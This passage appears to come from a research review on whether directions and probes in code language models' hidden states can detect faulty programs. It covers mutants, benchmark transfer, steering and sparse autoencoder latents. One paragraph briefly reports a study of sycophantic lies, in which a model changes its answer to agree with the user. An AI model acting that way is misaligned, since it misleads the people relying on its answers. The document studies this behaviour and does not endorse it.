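| Delete an arithmetic operation | `for i in range(1, n):` | 10 |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `for i in range(1, n - 1):` | 6 |
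| Replace a constant | `for i in range(2, n + 1):` | 14 |
| Insert an arithmetic operation | `total += i + 1` | 20 |
| Delete a statement | `total = 0` disappears | Crash |

The first edit changes `n + 1` to `n`, producing an off-by-one error. Other edits replace `==` with `!=`, swap one variable for another, remove a condition, or make the function return `None`.

Some edits don't change what a program does, so the researchers ran every mutant and kept only those that failed the tests. This left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

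The last row of the table shows that a planted fault isn't always a logical error. Deleting a statement can remove a variable's definition, and the program then crashes on an undefined name. Statement deletion was the most common operator on BigCodeBench, producing about 31% of mutants. The most common operator on HumanEval was constant replacement, which usually gives a wrong result instead of a crash. The researchers report how often they used the most common operators but not the accuracy for each operator, so their results don't show whether off-by-one errors are easier to detect than missing statements.

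They also had a larger Qwen model rewrite the mutants, for instance by renaming variables, and kept a rewrite only if it failed the same way as the original mutant. A direction that depends on names or layout should do worse when the training pairs include these rewrites.

### Telling mutants apart and choosing among real attempts

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether a direction from mutants could separate other reference solutions from their mutants. It did so with an accuracy of 83.3% on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. They then used the same directions to choose among the original four candidates. This table gives the accuracy on that task for mean-difference directions from each source, averaged over models, prompts and reading positions:

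| Training pairs | Origin of the two programs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and failing attempts, same benchmark | Different | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Reference solutions and failing attempts, MBPP+ | Different | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Synthetic tasks, both solutions from one model | Same | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Reference solutions and their mutants, same benchmark | Same | 19.6% | 47.6% |
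| The same, with rewritten mutants added | Partly different | 19.0% | 48.5% |

Isolating the fault did not help on either benchmark. On BigCodeBench, the direction from mutants was worse than guessing, even though it came from the same tasks and separated mutants well. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. Choosing it with BigCodeBench's own candidates instead of mutants raised accuracy to 32.9%, and the best layer would have given 36.8%.

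The drop from 71.6% to 47.6% on HumanEval looks like a failure too, but the two tests have different chance levels. The mutant test offers two programs and the candidate test offers four. The scores can be converted if one assumes that the scores of correct and faulty programs follow bell curves of equal width, with centres $\delta$ standard deviations apart. The expected accuracies are then

$$P_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_4 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(t - \delta)\,\Phi(t)^3\,dt$$

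where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. One finds $\delta$ from the accuracy on mutants and uses it to calculate what the direction would score among four candidates if it separated real attempts equally well:

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy on mutants | Expected among four | Actual among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral | 63.0% | 38% | 39.3% |
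| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 64.2% | 40% | 37.8% |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 75.0% | 54% | 52.5% |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 84.2% | 68% | 60.7% |
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 81.2% | 63% | 17.5% |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 78.2% | 58% | 20.1% |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 84.4% | 68% | 22.7% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen | 89.4% | 77% | 18.3% |

On HumanEval, the direction carries over almost completely in three of the four models and mostly in Qwen. This result is more favourable than the paper's summary suggests, since a direction derived only from small planted faults also detects mistakes that other models made independently. It may not apply to purely logical errors, though, because the failing HumanEval attempts come from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and some of those attempts probably crash.

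On BigCodeBench, there is no transfer at all.

### Why the direction might fail on BigCodeBench

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of itself and judging an independent attempt are different abilities. This conclusion describes the BigCodeBench result well but doesn't explain why the HumanEval result is different.

The size of real mistakes may be part of the reason. Gros and Devanbu had stronger models repair GPT-4o's failing solutions with as few changes as possible. The repairs replaced an average of 7.5 tokens, or 16% of the solution, on an extended version of HumanEval, and 97.3 tokens, or 46%, on the harder LiveCodeBench. Mistakes on easy tasks can therefore resemble a planted fault, while solutions to hard tasks often go wrong in many places. They did not use BigCodeBench, but its tasks are also difficult, and the test includes only tasks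 that all three models supplying the failing attempts had failed.

The origin of the programs is another possible reason. On BigCodeBench, the two sources that pair programs of different origins score above chance, and the two that pair programs of the same origin score below it. This would be expected if success there mostly means recognizing the reference solution. Adding faulty programs (mutants) that a model had rewritten did not raise the score, which counts against this explanation. But those rewrites still follow the reference solution's structure, so they may not resemble a model's own attempts closely enough to raise the score.

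As with the Java bug fixes, a direction from mutants might detect the edit instead of the error. Changing one token in finished code usually makes it less predictable, so the direction could be tracking how surprising the code is to the model. On BigCodeBench, the reference solution is usually the most surprising of the four candidates, so such a direction would tend to reject it, which would explain why all four models score below 25%. Surprise can't fully explain the HumanEval results, where picking the most probable candidate is right only 21–37% of the time and the direction does better in every model.

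Harmless edits are the natural control here too. Changing `<` to `<=` does no harm in a function that returns `-x` if `x < 0` and `x` otherwise, because `-0` equals `0`. The same edit is a bug in a function that should treat only people under 18 as minors, because it would include 18-year-olds. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared mutants that still pass their tests with mutants of the same program that fail. They used DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. A mean-difference direction separated passing from failing mutants with an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 mutants from MBPP+ and 0.692 on 334 from HumanEval+.

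Both programs contain the same kind of edit, so the direction must reflect something about the edit's consequences. The scores are modest, and slightly too high because the researchers chose the best layer on the same data. Still, this is the cleanest evidence so far that a model's hidden state contains information about small faults, though not necessarily only logical ones. The model is unusual in that it can also read the code after the fault.

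### One general direction or several specific ones

Miglani and colleagues also added the direction to DiffuCoder's activations while it wrote programs for 30 tasks. The model solved 15 tasks without steering, 14 when steered towards "correct", and 5 when steered towards "faulty". They suggest that a signal that only separates correct from faulty code is too coarse to repair errors, because a wrong boundary and a missing update need different changes.

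If errors have several signals, a direction from one kind of error may miss the others. But a general direction may exist even when a direction from one kind fails on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) showed this for true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes for ordinary kinds of truth, such as facts and logic, scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a general direction existed, but the narrower training sets were not enough to find it.

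The same could be true of code. Each direction in the table above comes from a single source of pairs. Nobody has reported training a direction on mutants, independent failing attempts and crashes together, then testing it on each kind separately. A direction that worked on all three would be good evidence for a common error signal. If it didn't work on all three, several signals would be more likely, though a single nonlinear signal would still be possible.

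### Moving to another benchmark

The models in the candidate test judge other models' code. Campos and colleagues, whose comparison of Python, C++ and Java found at most a weak shared signal within problems, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b judge their own solutions. This removes the difference in origin. They also moved their predictors between LiveCodeBench, which consists of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench. Here "single direction" is the principal-component method of Ribeiro and Devanbu, and the scores are AUROCs for whether a program passes its tests:

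| Model | Method | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Single direction | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.815 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 |
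| gpt-oss-20b | Single direction | 0.767 | 0.618 | 0.608 | 0.676 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.721 |

When the single direction is trained on one benchmark and tested on another, it always does worse than asking the model whether the program is correct. Its score on BigCodeBench barely drops when it is trained on LiveCodeBench instead, but only because that score is already low (about 0.6).

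That weakness also supports the suspicion about the programs' origin. By the conversion above, the 50–56% that Ribeiro and Devanbu found among four candidates on BigCodeBench corresponds to roughly 73–77% when choosing between two. When all the programs come from one model, the same kind of direction reaches only 0.59–0.61, even though recognizing hard problems also raises this score. The comparison is only approximate because the models differ.

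Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's own "Yes" or "No" about a program is right. They looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the answer by copying six dimensions from one program's run into another's, and training the choice of dimensions until the second run gave the first run's answer. A probe on these six dimensions was the most reliable predictor for Qwen when the programming language changed, with an AUROC of 0.728 compared with 0.668 for a probe on the whole state. It had no such advantage in gpt-oss. No method predicted correctness reliably across benchmarks.

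At some layers of gpt-oss, the copied dimensions produced the intended answer in 91–95% of cases, but a probe on them was barely better than chance (0.52–0.58) at predicting whether the answer was right when the programming language changed. The part of a model that controls its answers about code can therefore be a poor predictor of whether the code is faulty. Similarly, steering Claude 3 Sonnet's code error latent changed whether the model predicted an error message, but this could not show how accurately the latent detects errors.

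### What one direction can miss

A model could have excellent latents for particular errors even if no single direction works well. Suppose there are $K$ equally common kinds of error, each with its own latent that has strength $a$ on that error and zero otherwise, and suppose the latents' directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_K$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. The mean difference between faulty and correct programs is then

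$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{a}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{d}_k$$

and a program with an error of kind $k$ moves along this direction by

$$a\,\mathbf{d}_k \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{K}}$$

With 25 kinds of error, the signal on the combined direction is a fifth as strong as on the latent for the error in question, but unrelated differences between programs add just as much noise. If the planted faults involve some of these latents and real mistakes involve others, the direction won't transfer to real mistakes at all. A dictionary could still contain a precise latent for off-by-one errors.

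A direction can also combine information that no single latent captures. In two of the six diffusion models that Miglani and colleagues tested, the correctness direction was strongly linked to words like "wrong" and "incorrect". In the other four, it had little link to such words but still separated passing from failing programs. A latent with a similar direction in one of these four models would be hard to find from the tokens it promotes.

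Ribeiro and colleagues propose using SAEs to find out what their directions consist of. Their mutants would also suit a search for narrow latents, because the mutation operators already sort the faults by type.

In *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, Huang and Nishikino (2025) trained TopK SAEs for Code Llama, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, partly on code with deleted or swapped lines, and then trained a classifier on the latents to find faulty lines. In preliminary experiments, finer mutations brought no significant improvement, perhaps because they barely affected the hidden states. The researchers also used activations from the first quarter of the layers, which may be too early for logical errors.
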